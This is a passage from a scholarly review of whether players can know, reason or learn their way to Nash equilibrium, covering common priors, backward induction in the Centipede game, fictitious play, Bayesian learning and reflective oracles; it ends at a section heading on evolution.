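With three or more players, the conditions are much stronger. The players must have a common prior, and their conjectures must be common knowledge, though the payoffs and the players' rationality still need only be mutual knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger show why with an example in which A and B play ordinary Matching Pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. C can take 2 for certain or bet on a match, which gives 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, A and B each show heads with probability 1/2. The bet is then worth 1.5 on average, so C takes the 2.

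Now suppose C agrees that A and B are each equally likely to show heads or tails, but thinks there is a 75% chance that their coins will match. The bet is worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. A and B each still think the other is equally likely to show either side. Without a common prior, all of this can be common knowledge, along with everyone's rationality. Everyone agrees about each individual player, but their beliefs don't form an equilibrium.

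A common prior isn't enough to prevent this if the conjectures are only mutually known. C may be unable to tell a situation in which the coins match from one in which they don't. If the first is three times as likely, he thinks there is a 75% chance of a match. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a common prior in which this happens while everyone knows everyone else's conjecture. They can extend it so that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on for any finite number of levels, but not to common knowledge.

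Common knowledge of the conjectures closes this gap by making the players' actions independent. If A's conjecture is common knowledge, it must be the same whichever action he takes. Under a common prior, his action therefore carries no information about what B and C will do. The same is true of B and C, so all three choices are independent and any two players have the same belief about the third. Halpern and Moses stated independence as a condition on the prior, but here it follows from what the players know.

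These theorems assume that players already know each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger give one example of how this could happen, though they say they don't want to make too much of it. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and knows what they are, so she knows his conjecture about her. The example also depends on a population with a history. In that respect it resembles the customs and conversations that can help players reach an equilibrium without these theorems.

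They say explicitly that their model is descriptive. It can show whether the players' beliefs and actions are in equilibrium, but not why the players hold those beliefs or what they should do. This makes the theorems a poor substitute for Harsanyi's theory, which was meant to determine what players should expect. The theorems also don't single out one equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium of a game has possible beliefs that satisfy the conditions.

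Paulo Barelli (2009), Ziv Hellman (2013), and Christian Bach and Elias Tsakas (2014) later obtained Aumann and Brandenburger's results under somewhat weaker assumptions about common knowledge, according to *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (Brandl and Brandt, 2023). The weaker assumptions are easier to satisfy, but they don't determine what strangers should believe about each other.

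Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, proves that players' knowledge that everyone's beliefs will turn out to be correct can contradict their knowledge that everyone is rational. Players therefore cannot always rely on the former to work out the right conjectures. In the earlier example, two friends each get 3 if they meet at the event they prefer, 1 if they meet at the other, and nothing if they don't meet. A prefers the concert and B prefers the film. A knows that B will predict his choice correctly and choose her best reply, so he expects 3 from the concert and 1 from the film, and goes to the concert. By the same reasoning, B goes to the film, and both predictions are wrong.

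Ismail shows that the same contradiction can arise in a game with a single equilibrium that players could find by deleting strictly dominated strategies. It doesn't arise in two-person zero-sum games. There, a player who expects the opponent to predict him correctly will use a maximin strategy, and two maximin strategies are best replies to each other.

The contradiction depends on a questionable step, in which A reasons as if B's prediction would change with his choice. But she makes her prediction without seeing what he does, so if she has predicted that he will go to the film, his going to the concert would only make her prediction wrong. If we reject this step, the friends can be rational and have correct beliefs whether they both go to the concert or both go to the film, but they would still have no way of telling which to expect. Whether or not we accept the step, knowing that their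 beliefs will be correct doesn't tell the friends what to believe.

### Which actions are plausible?

In July 2026, Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, published a justification of equilibrium for two players that doesn't require them to know each other's conjectures. They consider theories that say which of each player's actions are plausible, both in the whole game and in every smaller game that we can make by removing actions. A theory must meet two conditions:

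- Rationality: there is a single belief about the other player to which all of a player's plausible actions are best replies.
- Inheritance: if we remove implausible actions, the plausible ones remain plausible.

Suppose the plausible actions are S for A and T for B. If we remove B's implausible actions, S must remain plausible, so there is a single belief q about B's choice from T to which every action in S is a best reply. If we instead remove A's implausible actions, there is likewise a single belief p about A's choice from S to which every action in T is a best reply. Then p gives positive probability only to best replies to q, and q only to best replies to p, so p and q form a Nash equilibrium.

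Although every action was rationalizable in the earlier three-by-three game, a theory that meets both conditions must select Middle and Centre, the game's only equilibrium. Top was a best reply for A if he expected Left, and Bottom was a best reply if he expected Right. But no single belief makes both of them best replies, because Middle's payoff is always 1 more than the average of the payoffs from Top and Bottom.

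Brandl and Brandt's main result is that in almost all zero-sum games, exactly one theory meets both conditions. Under this theory, an action is plausible if and only if it has positive probability in equilibrium. The exceptions are games with coincidences among the payoffs, and even there the conditions can be enough. In Aumann's zero-sum game, for example, they allow only Top and Left, so the players can't both expect to win 3.

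The result doesn't determine how likely each plausible action is. In the game between Holmes and Moriarty, both stations are plausible for both men, and the conditions don't require Holmes to get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6. He can act on his hunch that Moriarty will go on to Dover.

Brandl and Brandt relate this to Daniel Ellsberg's 1956 question of why a player should stick to an equilibrium strategy against an opponent who may be naive. They answer that a player can depart from the equilibrium probabilities but should not use an action outside the equilibrium. However, if A had good evidence that B always plays Centre in Aumann's game, he would be foolish to play Top, which would give him 2, when Middle would give him 9. Middle is implausible under the theory because B has no plausible reason to choose Centre, but that doesn't matter if A has watched her choose it.

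In coordination games, the conditions don't select an equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, they allow the same three theories that passed van Damme's test: only Stag, only Hare, or both. Brandl and Brandt say the choice between equilibria is a matter of convention.

Sometimes no theory meets both conditions. Take the three-by-three game that the players solved by elimination, where the answer was Row 1 and Column 1, and give A a fourth row:

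| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 4** | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 0 |

If we remove Row 3, elimination leads to Row 2 and Column 2. If we remove Row 4 instead, it leads to Row 1 and Column 1, as before. By inheritance, all four of these actions must be plausible when only Rows 1 and 2 are left. But B has no belief that makes both Column 1 and Column 2 best replies, because Column 3 is better whenever the two are equally good. This difficulty arises even though the full game has only one equilibrium.

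Brandl and Brandt describe their rationality condition as a requirement on each player separately, but it is more demanding than that suggests. In the earlier three-by-three game, we might call Top plausible because A could expect Left, and Bottom plausible because he could expect Right. A would be rational in either case. The condition rules this out by requiring one belief to support every plausible action, much as van Damme's single list did. This requirement has some merit, since a player who chose Top and Bottom equally often, without regard to what B was doing, would do better to play Middle every time. But a player who meets a stranger once isn't following such a policy. The players must also agree on which actions are plausible, so the approach replaces knowledge of conjectures with a shared theory. It also doesn't extend directly to three or more players, who might disagree about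 a third player or think that the others' choices are correlated.

In their 2023 paper, Brandl and Brandt had characterised Nash equilibrium for any number of players by comparing behaviour in different games. They used three axioms:

- Players give some probability to an action that is strictly better than all their others, whatever the other players do.
- Adding or deleting an exact duplicate of an action makes no real difference.
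- If the players might use certain strategies in each of two games, they might also use them when a coin toss decides which of the two they are playing, and they have to choose before the toss.

The only theory that satisfies all three axioms and gives an answer for every game is the one that allows every Nash equilibrium and nothing else. Any theory that selects among equilibria, as Harsanyi's did, must therefore violate at least one of the axioms. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory violates the second, because listing a mistake twice can change its recommendation.

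The 1988 theory also violates the third axiom, but this violation is easier to defend. Suppose the two friends each get 3 if they meet at the concert. If they meet at the film, one gets 8 and the other gets 1, and a coin toss decides which. If they knew the result of the toss, the theory would select the concert, because the product of their payoffs is 9 there and 8 at the film. Before the toss, each expects 4.5 from the film, so the theory selects the film. The third axiom requires the concert to remain a possible answer, but it is hard to see why two rational friends should go there when both expect to do better at the film.

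## Is common knowledge of rationality a coherent assumption?

Many of the arguments so far assume common knowledge of rationality. The game theorist Ken Binmore, in 1987 and 1988, and Sugden, in 1991, asked whether players could have such knowledge.

### A regress with no starting point

To predict whether a rational B will show heads in the lopsided Matching Pennies, A must first predict her conjecture about what he will do. But she bases that conjecture on what she thinks he believes about her, and he is still trying to decide what to believe about her. He can go on to consider what she thinks he thinks she believes, but each step only replaces one unknown belief with another.

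The loop of beliefs that made heads rationalizable gives A no reason to adopt those beliefs instead of the ones that support tails. Sugden says that to explain A's choice we would need to find the end of the chain, and it has none. According to Cubitt and Sugden, Binmore drew a similar lesson from imagining the players as computers that try to simulate each other, and called perfect rationality "an unattainable ideal".

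Sugden compares A with someone forecasting whether it will rain in Norwich in ten days. A forecaster has climate records, measurements of air pressure and temperature, and a theory of how these change. Forecasters may disagree, but each can explain how they arrived at their probability. A can't do the same, because common knowledge of rationality is a theoretical idealisation, and records of how real people play may not apply to players who satisfy it. He has to deduce B's behaviour from the theory's premises, which don't determine it.

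The player also can't decline to guess, because the theory defines a rational player as one who maximises expected payoff, and doing so requires a probability. Sugden concludes that the assumption is incoherent in games like this one, because it requires players to have beliefs that they may have no way of forming.

This seems too strong if the players have other information. If a friend of B's tells A that B likes showing heads, A can reason from that, and both players' rationality can still be common knowledge. But Harsanyi claimed that payoffs and mutual rationality were enough to determine what players should expect, and Sugden's argument counts fully against that claim.

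### Consistent beliefs that nobody could work out

A defender can reply that the assumption is consistent. In one model of the lopsided Matching Pennies, the four possible outcomes have the probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9 that Aumann's theorem requires, and each player knows only their own choice. Each player's choice is then a best reply to their beliefs in all four cases, so the players' rationality can be common knowledge. Cubitt and Sugden confirm that a consistent model of this kind exists for every game with finitely many players and strategies.

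They also point out that these models describe beliefs the players already have, but not the reasoning that led to them. The theorems that Halpern and Moses review have the same limitation. One is that a strategy is rationalizable exactly when a player uses it in some model with common knowledge of rationality. The beliefs in such a model fit together, but the theorem doesn't give a player a way to arrive at them. The reply therefore answers the charge of contradiction, but it requires conceding that players may be unable to reason their way to the beliefs they need.

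Even consistency can fail if we expect rational players to be a little cautious. Cubitt and Sugden consider players who treat the other players' choices as independent and give some probability to every action that another player might rationally choose, and none to any other action. In one example, two drivers approach each other on a road with a single middle lane for overtaking. Neither minds whether they overtake or stay in their own lane, but both do worse if both pull out. If A might rationally pull out, B has to allow for that, so she should stay in her lane. If he wouldn't, she can safely pull out. So exactly one of them may rationally pull out, but the game is symmetrical and gives them no way to tell which.

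With three players, the result is a contradiction. Tom, Dick and Harry are staying at an isolated hotel, where each can eat in his room or in the restaurant. Tom wants to avoid Dick, Dick wants to avoid Harry, and Harry wants to avoid Tom, but otherwise they don't mind where they eat. If Dick might rationally go to the restaurant, Tom should stay in his room. Harry can then go to the restaurant, so Dick should stay in his room. But if Dick should stay in his room, Tom can go to the restaurant, so Harry should stay in his room, and Dick can then go to the restaurant.

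We could avoid the contradiction by not requiring caution. But if Dick doesn't mind where he eats, it is hard to see why Tom should be certain that Dick will stay in his room. Cubitt and Sugden keep the requirement and instead allow that reasoning may not settle whether an action is rational. This removes the contradiction, but Tom still doesn't know whether he can safely go to the restaurant.

### The Centipede game

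Sugden's other argument concerns games in which players take turns. His example is a short version of the Centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. The player whose turn it is can stop the game or pay £1 to continue. If he continues, a bank pays the other player £10. A moves first, then B, then A again, and the game ends after A's second move whatever he does. Each player's payoff is the money he ends up with.

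| How the game ends | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at his first move | 0 | 0 |
| B stops at her move | −1 | 10 |
| A stops at his second move | 9 | 9 |
| A continues at his second move | 8 | 19 |

The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last move. If A gets a second move, he will stop, because stopping gives him 9 and continuing gives him 8. B can predict this, so at her move she expects 9 from continuing and 10 from stopping, and she will stop. A can predict that, so at his first move he expects −1 from continuing and 0 from stopping. He therefore stops at once and both get nothing, although they could have had 9 each.

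Stopping is rational for A only if he would do worse by continuing, which depends on what B would do next. According to the argument, B would stop because she would expect A, as a rational player, to stop at his second move. But A would have just made a move that, according to the same argument, a rational player never makes, so she might reasonably doubt that he is rational.

A small doubt about whether the other player will stop would be enough to justify continuing. If B thinks A will continue at his second move with probability p, she expects 9(1 − p) + 19p = 9 + 10p from continuing, which is more than the 10 she gets from stopping if p is above 0.1. Similarly, A should continue at his first move if he thinks B will continue with probability above 0.1.

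Sugden argues that if rationality is common knowledge, A can't work out what B would do. She would first have to explain why B had continued, and the assumption rules out every explanation. Sugden concludes that rationality can't be common knowledge in this game, although two people could obviously play it.

### What would happen if A continued?

Bonanno (1991), in *The Logic of Rational Play in Games of Perfect Information*, quotes a 1988 passage in which Harsanyi and Selten discuss a similar question. In their example, A can end the game, which gives him 0 and B 2, or he can let B choose between 1 each and −1 each. In one equilibrium, A ends the game because B plans to choose −1 each. Her plan is a conditional statement, "if A lets me choose, I will choose −1 each." A material implication is true whenever its first part is false, so if the statement is read that way, it is true because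 A doesn't let her choose. But as a counterfactual, a claim about what she would do if he did, it is false, because a rational player would take the 1. Harsanyi and Selten therefore rejected this equilibrium.

That counterfactual is easy to judge, because B prefers 1 to −1 whatever she thinks of A. But in the Centipede game, her best reply depends on what A will do at his second move, and his first move may be evidence about that. Bonanno's results also suggest that repeated moves cause the difficulty. He treats strategies as material implications and uses a simple axiom of rationality, which yields the backward-induction outcome only in games where no player moves more than once in any course of play.

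Aumann defended backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see all the earlier moves. In his model, which *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains, each player knows their own strategy, including what they would do at points that play never reaches. Aumann assumed it was common knowledge that every player would act rationally even at those points, a condition he called substantive rationality. The steps of backward induction follow easily from this assumption.

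Aumann had insisted that his conclusions did not cover what players would do off the backward-induction path. Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, argued that this leaves out the most important question, since a rational player stays on the path because of what would happen if he left it. Leaving it would be evidence of irrationality, which the other players would be foolish to ignore when deciding how to respond. Binmore replied that Aumann's conclusions therefore did not establish whether it is rational to stay on the path.

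*On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) showed that this game doesn't need the stronger assumption. A will stop at his first move if players commonly know at the start that everyone will be rational at the moves they actually get to make. Suppose play reached A's second move. He would stop there, and B would have known this, so she would have done better to stop at her own move. So play can't get past B's move. If it reached B's move, A would have known that B was going to stop, so he would have done better to stop at once.

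The proof works, but it shows only that A can't continue if rationality is common knowledge, not why stopping is his best choice. Aumann counts a choice as rational if the player doesn't know that another would give him more. By this standard, A could rationally stop even if he were 90% sure that B would continue. Aumann says the theorem also holds if rational players maximise expected payoff. But then A must think the chance that B would continue is at most 10%, and the proof gives no reason why he should think so.

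Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* describes a 1998 conference discussion in which Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker then stated the theorem that it doesn't. Halpern shows that Aumann and Stalnaker differ mainly in how they interpret the claim that a player would be rational if play reached a certain point.

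A game in which A and B always get the same payoff illustrates this. They get 2 each if A stops at his first move, 1 each if B stops at her move, 0 each if A stops at his second move, and 3 each if nobody stops. Backward induction gives them 3 each. But suppose they commonly know that A will stop at once, that B would stop if he didn't, and that A would continue at his second move. On Aumann's reading, we judge B's plan by what she actually knows about A's strategy. She knows he would continue at his second move, so her plan to stop is irrational. On Stalnaker's reading, we imagine that A has continued at his first move and ask what she would believe then. She might conclude that he blunders and would do so again at his second move, so stopping would be rational for her. A knows that she would stop, so it is rational for him to stop at once and get 2.

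Stalnaker's reading seems more relevant to A's decision, because A needs to know what B would do after seeing A continue. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Stalnaker (1996) argues more generally that people deliberating must consider what would happen in situations they know will never arise.

### Explaining a surprise

If B knows that A is rational, then A is rational, and she will never have to change her mind. But if she only believes it, even with certainty, he can surprise her. Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, shows that A can then continue in the Centipede game even though there is common belief in rationality at the start. The reasoning is the same as in Hammond's example of B's generous plan. If B is certain that A will stop at once, she loses nothing by planning to continue. If A is certain that this is her plan, he should continue, intending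 to stop at his second move and collect 9. Both are rational, and neither doubts the other's rationality at any level of belief.

A's reasoning is flawed because he expects B to carry out a plan she made for a situation she thought would never arise. Once he continues, she will realise that she was wrong about him and may reconsider the plan. In *Belief revision in games*, Stalnaker (1998) concludes that whether a choice is rational depends on both the players' beliefs and their policies for revising those beliefs after a surprise. B could explain A's first move in at least three ways.

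| B's explanation | What she expects at A's second move | Her best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A slipped, and is very unlikely to slip again | He will stop | Stop |
| A is rational but thought she would continue | He will stop | Stop |
| A isn't reliably rational | He may well continue | Continue |

Selten proposed the first explanation in 1975, and he and Harsanyi also used tiny chances of mistakes in their 1988 theory. Sugden notes that this explanation would justify backward induction but that many commentators find it psychologically unconvincing, because one mistake would normally make us think another more likely.

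We can represent these explanations mathematically, but the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one of them. In ordinary probability theory, B's beliefs are undefined after an event to which she gave probability zero. Halpern and Moses instead use infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Suppose ε is an infinitesimal. If B initially gives probability ε to A continuing once and then stopping, and ε² to his continuing twice, then after he continues once she will be almost certain that he is about to stop. If she gives both possibilities probability ε, she will think there is an even chance that he will continue again, and so should continue herself.

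Sugden considers players who keep their common belief in rationality as long as nothing they observe contradicts it. This assumption still implies that A stops at once. A's beliefs must therefore make stopping worthwhile, which limits how likely he can think it is that B would lose confidence in him. Premises that mention only rational people thus imply something about how rational people regard irrational ones, and Sugden concludes that common belief in rationality contains hidden assumptions about irrational behaviour. *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (Reny 1995) also argues that rationality can't remain a common belief throughout every possible course of play, so departing from backward induction can be rational even if everyone starts with that belief.

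Defenders of backward induction can appeal to the second explanation. In Brandenburger's version, players have backup hypotheses in case their main one fails, and they treat rational behaviour as infinitely more likely than irrational behaviour. If rationality is also a common belief, A must stop at once in the Centipede game.

This isn't enough in the game with identical payoffs. If A is sure that B would stop, both of his plans that begin by continuing are irrational, so B may consider either one more likely. Brandenburger reports that Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi solved the problem by including every belief a player might hold. B can then explain A's first move by supposing that he expects her to continue, and she has good reason to do so. They proved that, under this condition, common belief in rationality always leads to the backward-induction path. Brandenburger adds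 that a paradox like Russell's in set theory places limits on models this rich.

The 2009 paper *Keep 'hoping' for rationality* suggests another policy, based on a concept it calls *dynamic rationality*. The meaning of this concept changes each time the players learn something, so a player can become rational in this sense even after the players have learned that he was not. In the Centipede game, B could accept that A's first move was irrational and still expect him to be rational from then on, so she would stop, as backward induction requires.

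Looking for a rational explanation is sensible in the game with identical payoffs, since A would have no reason to give up 2 only to settle for 0 later. It is less obviously right in the Centipede game, where a rational explanation requires B to suppose that A was badly wrong about her. She could just as reasonably think there is more than a 10% chance that he will do something odd again. Harsanyi could add a postulate that ruled out this belief, as he did for bargaining, but it would be another assumption about what rational players expect, and maximising expected payoff wouldn't justify it.

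## Can players reason or learn their way to equilibrium?

If players can't deduce what to expect of each other, they could start with a guess and improve it. Equilibrium would then be the point at which their beliefs stop changing. They could improve the guess by reasoning before a single game, or by learning over many rounds of play.

### Deliberation before play

Brian Skyrms developed the first version in a 1990 book, which Harper (1993) reviews in *Dynamic Deliberation*. Each player begins undecided, with some probability of choosing each action. A calculates what each of his actions would give him against B's current probabilities, and compares this with what he expects from his own mixture. He then shifts probability towards the actions that do better than the mixture. B does the same. Each can reproduce the other's calculation, so both know the new probabilities and can repeat the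 process.

Players could use various rules to decide how far to shift. Under what Skyrms calls the Darwin rule, a player multiplies the probability of each action by its expected payoff and divides by the expected payoff of the current mixture. The Nash rule, which Pacuit sets out, changes an action's probability from p to

(k·p + c)/(k + C),

where c is the amount by which the action beats the current mixture, or zero if it doesn't, and C is the total of these amounts for all the player's actions. The number k measures the player's caution.

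If no action beats a player's current mixture, that mixture is a best reply to the other player's probabilities. So when both players stop deliberating, their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, provided that neither ruled out an action from the start.

This doesn't settle which equilibrium they will reach. Suppose that in Stag Hunt, player A starts with a 0.5 probability of hunting stag and player B with 0.9. The table shows how these probabilities change under each rule, with k = 1 for the Nash rule.

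| Stage | Darwin rule: A | Darwin rule: B | Nash rule: A | Nash rule: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under the Darwin rule, both probabilities are above 2/3 by stage 4, so both hunters end up hunting stag. Under the Nash rule, both are below 2/3 after one stage, and the hunters end up hunting hare, as they would under the tracing procedure. The hunters therefore need to know each other's rule as well as each other's starting point. Skyrms assumes that the rules and starting points are common knowledge, which is a strong assumption to make about strangers.

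Deliberation may also never stop. Suppose both players in the lopsided Matching Pennies use the Darwin rule and start with a 0.35 probability of heads, very close to the equilibrium value of 1/3. B's probability of heads is 0.27 after three stages and 0.47 after six, and the swings keep growing.

Harper objects mainly to the starting point. In one of his examples, A can end the game, which gives each player 1, or choose Up or Down. If A doesn't end the game, B has to guess which he chose, and gets 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. A's payoffs are as follows.

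| | B guesses Up | B guesses Down |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Up** | 3 | −2 |
| **A: Down** | 2 | −1 |

If all the starting probabilities are equal, A expects 0.5 from Up and 0.5 from Down, but gets 1 by ending the game. Deliberation therefore leads him to end it, while Up and Down remain equally likely and B has no reason to favour either guess. But Harper argues that Down can't be part of a rational solution, since B would anticipate it and A would get −1 when he could have had 1. If A doesn't end the game, B should therefore guess Up, and A can get 3. To reach this outcome by deliberation, the players would need different starting probabilities. Harper points out that classical game theory was supposed to supply reasons for that kind of choice.

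As in the tracing procedure, the players observe nothing new between stages, but Skyrms holds that the calculation itself gives them information. Harper tested whether the Darwin rule could be a case of Jeffrey's rule, a standard way of updating beliefs on uncertain evidence. In his example, that would have required an impossible probability of 1.2.

Skyrms later proposed a rule that looks more like learning from experience. Each player works out the other's best action, counts it as if they had seen the other choose it, and adjusts their probabilities to fit the new count. They repeat this until the probabilities settle. Game theorists had already studied a similar rule for players who count each other's actual choices.

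### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player assumes the other will keep choosing each action as often as before, and plays a best reply. In the lopsided Matching Pennies, A shows heads if B has shown heads more than a third of the time, and B shows heads if A has less than a third of the time. Suppose both show heads in the first round, and a player who is indifferent repeats their last choice.

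| Rounds | A shows | B shows | A's heads so far | B's heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2–4 | Heads | Tails | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 5–13 | Tails | Tails | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| 14–19 | Tails | Heads | 4 of 19 | 7 of 19 |
| 20–23 | Heads | Heads | 8 of 23 | 11 of 23 |
| 24–34 | Heads | Tails | 19 of 34 | 11 of 34 |
| 35–58 | Tails | Tails | 19 of 58 | 11 of 58 |

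Both frequencies eventually approach 1/3, though slowly. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play leads to equilibrium frequencies in every two-person zero-sum game. According to Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996), each player's frequencies also converge to equilibrium in games with two players and two actions each.

But the players aren't learning to predict each other. A loses every round from 24 to 34 because he treats B's long run of tails as chance. B then loses the next 24 rounds. Neither player ever randomises, though an observer who saw only the totals might think that both did.

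Even when each player's frequencies match an equilibrium, their combined behaviour may not. Suppose two friends, A and B, each choose between a concert and a film, and each get 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. On the first evening, A goes to the concert and B to the film. If they use fictitious play and repeat their last choice when indifferent, they will always switch events at the same time and never meet. Each goes to each event about half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but in that equilibrium they would meet on about half the evenings.

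When each player has three actions, the frequencies may never settle. In an example of Lloyd Shapley's from the 1960s, A and B each choose 1, 2 or 3. A gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the same number as B, and B gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the number after A's, with 1 coming after 3. All other payoffs are 0. When A chooses 1, B learns to choose 2, so A learns to choose 2, so B learns to choose 3, and so on. Each run of the same choices is longer than the last, which keeps the frequencies from converging. Nachbar finds it disturbing that such a cycle can be obvious to an observer while the players fail to notice it.

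### A grain of truth

A more sophisticated player would consider that the other player might also be learning. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a result about games in which everyone does this. Their players repeat a game indefinitely and observe each other's actions. Each player starts with a probability distribution over the strategies the others might use over the whole series, updates it by Bayes's rule, and always plays a best reply. The players don't need a common prior or any knowledge of each other's payoffs.

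The crucial condition is that each player gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are using. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. If it holds, the players eventually learn to predict each other's play almost perfectly. Their play also becomes close to an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy.

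Even if A gives B's real strategy a probability of only 1%, rival hypotheses that make clearly worse predictions tend to lose probability to the true one. The only rivals that can remain plausible are those that make nearly the same predictions.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example based on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player thinks the other will cooperate until some fixed round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for ever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect first. This reply is itself one of the strategies the players consider possible, so their beliefs contain a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever. But if they also think the other might play tit for tat, copying the other player's last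 action, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider possible.

The example also shows how different an equilibrium of a repeated game can be from an equilibrium of one round. Cooperating for ever can be an equilibrium because players will punish a defector later, which they can't do in a single round.

### Why good players are hard to predict

John Nachbar argued that the grain of truth is harder to obtain than it looks. Suppose that in ordinary Matching Pennies each player thinks the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin every round. They both show heads in the first round. A wants to match, and B's first choice has ruled out "always tails", so he decides to keep showing heads. B wants to differ, so she switches to tails for good. A has now seen both heads and tails, and concludes that B must be tossing a coin. Every choice would do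 equally well against a coin, so he continues to show heads. He loses every round after the first and attributes the losses to chance.

Each player considered only strategies that don't respond to what the other player does, so neither had considered the strategy the other used. If we added more flexible strategies to those they consider, the best reply would have to be more flexible still.

In the published version of *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) shows that in a large class of games, if both players play best replies to beliefs that are open-minded in a particular sense, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. For example, open-minded players who think a strategy possible also think it possible with heads and tails swapped, and they consider the same kinds of strategy for both players.

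The reason is easiest to see in Matching Pennies. For any deterministic strategy A might use, B has a counter-strategy that is about as simple and beats it every round. If A's strategy is a best reply to his beliefs, he must be practically certain that B won't use the counter-strategy, although he has no good reason to exclude it. Nachbar concludes that players who both optimise and predict must already be much of the way to equilibrium before they start to play.

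Whether players can learn their way to equilibrium depends on how much we expect them to be able to learn. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that they need to be able to predict only optimal play, not every strategy that someone might use. He shows that rational players can then learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

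Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, give an argument that holds whatever the players believe at the start. In their version of Matching Pennies, the loser buys the winner a prize, and how the coins land determines which prize it is, such as an ice cream or a bag of chips. The players' tastes never change, but neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each prize.

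Suppose B has been alternating between heads and tails, and A predicts that she will show tails next, so he will certainly show tails. But if B is good at predicting A, she will expect this and show heads, and his prediction will be wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent between the options.

Foster and Young show that players are practically never exactly indifferent between their options. After ten rounds, B's past observations might lead her to think A will show heads with probability 0.127. She would be indifferent only if her tastes made her options equally good at exactly that probability. She could have reached only finitely many predictions by then, but her tastes could take any value in a continuous range, so the chance of an exact match is zero. The same is true in every round. Foster and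 Young prove that in games like this at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rules the players use and however far ahead they look. The players' strategies don't come close to equilibrium either.

A's uncertainty about B's tastes resembles the private payoff terms in Harsanyi's 1973 explanation of mixed strategies. That explanation works for a single game, but if A meets the same B every day, her tastes stay the same and he has to predict what she in particular will do.

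### Programs that predict one another

Computer scientists have found a way to give players a grain of truth, at least when the players are programs. If A tries to predict B by running B's program, and B's program tries to predict A the same way, neither will ever finish. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed avoiding this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device. Any program can query it about whether a given program, possibly itself, will output 1 with probability greater than some number.

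The oracle avoids a paradox here because it is allowed to answer at random when the true probability is exactly the number in the question. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program will output 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle answering at random.

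Leike and colleagues used this idea to construct a very large class of strategies, containing every strategy a program can follow with access to the oracle. The class includes every strategy an ordinary program could follow. It also includes best replies to beliefs about which of these strategies the other players are using, so players can hold such beliefs and still be right about each other.

Leike and colleagues also consider players who don't know what game they are in. A player who wrongly believes that an action is disastrous may never try it, and so never discover the mistake. Players can avoid this problem by using Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acting for a while as if it were true, and then picking again. Leike and colleagues prove that players who do this eventually play approximate best replies to one another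 in any game that a computer could simulate.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completes the 2016 paper's unfinished proof for ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future end up randomising about equally between heads and tails.

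This doesn't contradict the negative results. Nachbar's theorem assumes that players who consider a randomising strategy also consider a deterministic one that always chooses an action the first might have chosen. The oracle class contains randomising strategies with no such deterministic version. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs that can take any value in a continuous range, which the oracle class doesn't allow. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs so that two actions become exactly equal in value.

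But all the players must use the same oracle. Suppose two programs play Stag Hunt, and each chooses a best reply to the oracle's prediction of the other's move. The oracle could consistently predict that both will hunt stag, or that both will hunt hare, so which equilibrium they reach depends on which oracle they share. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. A shared oracle serves the same purpose as a common prior, and two strangers have no more reason to share an oracle than to share a prior.

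Learning doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two players using Thompson sampling might not learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their behaviour depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

### Evolution

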